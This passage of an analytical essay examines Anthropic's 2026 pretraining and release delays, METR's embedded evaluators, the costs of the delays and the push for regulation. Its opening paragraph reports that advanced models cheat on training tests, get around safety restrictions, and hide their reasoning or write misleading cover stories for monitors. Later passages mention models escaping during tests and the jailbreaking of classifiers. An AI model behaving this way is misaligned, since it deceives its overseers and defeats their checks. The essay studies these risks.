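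Part of the worry was technical. More capable models get better at cheating on the tests used in reinforcement learning, sometimes by getting around safety restrictions. The sources also said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their written reasoning completely or wrote a misleading "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would succeed in tricking them, and that many current safety methods would then stop working.

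Keeping a model inside the company would cost a developer sales. It would prevent customers from misusing the model, but it would not stop the model from escaping during tests, as the Hugging Face attackers had. Anthropic's spokesperson made a similar point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company would still be able to use the model for research, so it could keep almost all of its lead over competitors. Stopping all training would be far more costly, and neither company has agreed to it.

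Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared that their leaders would choose profits over safety. This seems to conflict with Marks's remark about senior employees, unless he meant researchers rather than executives. The article combines complaints about the two companies, so readers cannot tell how many were about Anthropic.

### What Anthropic delayed

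Anthropic's spokesperson mentioned a pretraining delay in the same article. Six days later, on 30 November, Amodei (2026) gave details of the delay and announced several other restrictions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

| What Anthropic held back | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models, including some planned launches | Until its misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers were not good enough for more capable models |
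| Full use of one frontier model by its own employees | While it tested the model further | It needed stronger monitoring and controls |
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | It wanted better alignment and better security for the weights |
| Use of each new frontier model to make later ones more capable | 14 days, as a trial | To slow recursive self-improvement |

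News reports differed on what the six-week delay applied to. Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) connected it to a model's public release. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported a delay in training.

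The model whose pretraining Anthropic delayed cannot be one of the finished models it is also holding back, which have no announced release date. In the passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "delayed the pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks". Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large amount of data, so a model that has not yet begun this stage is months away from release.

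Amodei wrote that neither a security incident nor any credible suspicion of one had caused the pretraining delay. Most of OpenAI's pauses that year did have such a cause. Anthropic's delay also came unusually early. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after testing it, whereas Anthropic postponed a model that could not yet be tested.

### Two weeks before a model helps build its successor

For 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will not use it in research aimed at making future models more capable. According to Lotz, the rule lets Anthropic use the model for safety research immediately. Safety staff could therefore briefly have better tools than their colleagues.

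The cost depends on how much the new model speeds up research. Suppose researchers work *s* times as fast with it as with the previous model. During the wait they do 14 days of work at the old speed, which would have taken them only 14/*s* days with the new model, so they lose

*d* = 14(1 − 1/*s*)

days. If the new model makes research 20% faster, the wait costs about 2.3 days. If it doubles the speed, the wait costs seven. A developer that trained a new frontier model every 12 weeks, each 20% better for research than the last, would lose about 10 days a year. One that trained a model every four weeks and doubled its speed each time would lose about 91.

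The rule is therefore a small burden under ordinary conditions but a large one if AI begins to improve itself quickly, which is when a delay would matter most. Anthropic could also most easily justify abandoning a trial at that point, because a competitor without the rule would be pulling ahead. Amodei presented the rule as a small first step towards a legal speed limit.

### METR's doubts and the evaluators inside Anthropic

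On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, an outside assessment of the company's August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

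Jurkovic and colleagues called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief, and they worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote, but it removed nothing, and they did not change any conclusions while the company reviewed their text.

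METR's reasoning is a strong argument for the delay that Anthropic announced the following month. If models are safe mainly because they are weak, each stronger model removes part of that protection, and the company needs better safeguards before it trains the next one. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, ABC News reported, which left less time for safeguards to catch up. No one at Anthropic has said that METR's criticism led to the delay, but the timing makes some influence plausible.

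By then, Anthropic had given METR much better access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six people received company computers, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

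Embedded evaluators should make internal disputes easier to detect. They can watch a model during training, follow decisions about how to use it, and talk directly to employees, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). A worried researcher can speak to someone who already has permission to see the evidence. At OpenAI, by contrast, two of the safety researchers fired that autumn linked their dismissals to how they had communicated with outside safety groups.

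Anthropic also appointed the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years. An average of $200 million a year would be just under 0.8% of the hypothetical developer's revenue. Anthropic wants evaluators that hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially, but it acknowledged that nobody has settled how to pay for independent evaluation. Accenture, which earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, is less obviously independent than a nonprofit.

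### The cost for a newly listed company

In September, while preparing for its initial public offering, Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos to address complaints about cost, data sharing and excessive refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Its shares began trading on 19 November, after the largest initial public offering on record. Amodei was now adding obstacles for customers, although investors had reason to expect the company to remove them.

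If the pretraining delay eventually pushes back a release by the same six weeks, the hypothetical developer would lose $300 million at $50 million a week, or about 1.2% of its annual revenue. Anthropic might avoid some of that loss by shortening later stages of development. The hold on finished models costs it money sooner, because it loses sales each week it goes without a new product. But Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5.2 in November, so its customers already had a recent model.

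The delay could also leave computers idle. If the developer spent $10 billion a year on research computing and half of it stood unused for six weeks, it would waste about $575 million. But engineers could use most of those machines for other work. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and needed the computers for the next stages of their training, which would make the pause part of a normal cycle. Amodei said that Anthropic delayed the run, which implies that it had planned an earlier start, but only internal records could confirm this.

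A six-week delay could matter a great deal to Anthropic's position in the race. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It would halve a 12-week lead. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expected the company to end up with a lead of less than a month, so a six-week delay could put it behind. At the pace METR measured, six weeks of progress is also about equal to 12 weeks of progress a year earlier. Anthropic would lose less ground if rivals slowed down too, and OpenAI had recently stopped some of its training.

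CA23 interpreted Anthropic's behaviour as a plan to race to the most capable AI it can control, then use its lead to do alignment research. On that reading, the delay is a planned use of the lead. The company still gives up something its leaders value, but they would have decided to do so long before any employee objected.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published the essay, ABC News reported. Other news may have contributed, and one day's trading is a poor guide to what the delay will cost. But the rise does show that a newly listed company could announce a slower schedule without an immediate fall in its share price, and safety staff at other companies can cite it in their own arguments.

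### Whether staff changed their leaders' minds

In mid-August Anthropic considered a pause unnecessary, in September it supported a coordinated slowdown, and by the end of November it had unilaterally delayed a training run. During the same period a researcher resigned in protest and, according to Mills, many employees concluded that models like those they were building were too dangerous to release. Staff pressure could explain these changes in position.

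But Amodei gave reasons that would have been enough for him without pressure from staff. He had signed the July statement, and he said faster progress and the Hugging Face attack had prompted his September essay. Marks's resignation became public only days before the essay, which Amodei had probably already started writing. He wrote that he, his co-founders and employees had struggled with the tension between AI's benefits and risks since the company began. No public account describes an executive who wanted to start pretraining in November and gave way to objections.

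Employees can also influence leaders without winning an argument. Amodei wrote in his second essay that many recruits had joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Rivals then usually become more interested in the practice. People who join for that reason may leave if the company abandons the practice, so its leaders have to consider their reaction even when nobody threatens to resign. This resembles the bargaining that Buck Shlegeris described, although Anthropic's leaders seem to share many of their employees' fears.

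Staff probably made the most difference to the hold on new releases. Anthropic's safeguards team is responsible for testing the misuse classifiers and reporting when they fall short. Without its results, leaders might have launched the models on schedule. The pretraining delay depended more on a general judgement about the company's readiness, which Amodei and the other founders could have made themselves.

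Some of Mills's sources favoured ending the training of new models, but Amodei wrote the following week that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic delayed only one run, by six weeks, and kept working on its existing models. If employees had been asking for an indefinite halt, the delay was a small part of what they wanted, but it cost more than most safeguards that developers had accepted before.

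### Delay as an argument for regulation

Amodei openly described another purpose for the company's voluntary measures, calling them a "demonstration of our belief" in five principles for federal legislation. The principles cover risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. A politician who is told that a slowdown is impossible can now point to a leading company that says it has started one.

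The timing also suited a campaign. The Democrats had just won a majority in the House of Representatives, and their leader there, Hakeem Jeffries, had said AI regulation would be a top priority, Johnson reported. The new Congress meets in January, when Anthropic is due to decide whether to begin pretraining. A company that has already delayed a model also has a commercial interest in a law that makes its competitors delay theirs.

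Amodei considered limiting the computing power companies use for AI research, but preferred a law that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds until their safety and security had improved enough. He thought thresholds would give companies more reason to build safer technology. Such a law would resemble the promise Anthropic dropped from its RSP in February, except that a government would enforce it on every company.

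Outside critics may have had a clearer effect on this campaign than employees had on the delays. Anthropic's leaked bill would have overridden much of state law. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei wrote that any federal law should mainly set a minimum standard that states could exceed, and should not weaken companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed with both positions but still considered Anthropic's standard of safety woefully inadequate. The company may have planned some of these changes anyway, since Cimino had described the draft as incomplete.

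Amodei probably wanted the extra time and also saw how he could use it in Washington. If Anthropic had wanted only a demonstration, it could have announced the evaluators and the two-week wait, which were small sacrifices, without holding back finished models during its first weeks as a listed company. The political benefit partly made up for what Anthropic lost by waiting, so employees who favoured the delay had less persuading to do.

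### What January could reveal

Amodei promised to postpone pretraining further if he was not satisfied with Anthropic's progress on safety and security by January. When he announced the delay, he did not say how much progress would be enough. This leaves the decision to the leaders' judgement, as the revised RSP does in many cases.

An extension would be strong evidence of a large safety budget, especially if OpenAI or Google had released a better model in the meantime. If training begins on time, a specific account of new protections for the weights, better results on alignment tests and an explanation of the standard Anthropic applied would suggest that staff had used the six-week delay well. Without such an account, it will be harder to dismiss suspicions that the pause was part of a normal training cycle.

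METR's team could help settle that, because it can look at internal schedules and publish its conclusions about the risks. It could check when Anthropic originally planned to begin the run, what the computers were used for instead, and whether safety staff thought the company was ready. It could also find out whether safety staff advised waiting and the leaders started anyway, or whether the leaders planned to start and staff persuaded them to wait.

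Anthropic has tied its hold on releases to the quality of its misuse classifiers, which outside researchers can test by attacking them once the next model comes out. If they quickly find a universal jailbreak, the company probably resumed launches too soon.
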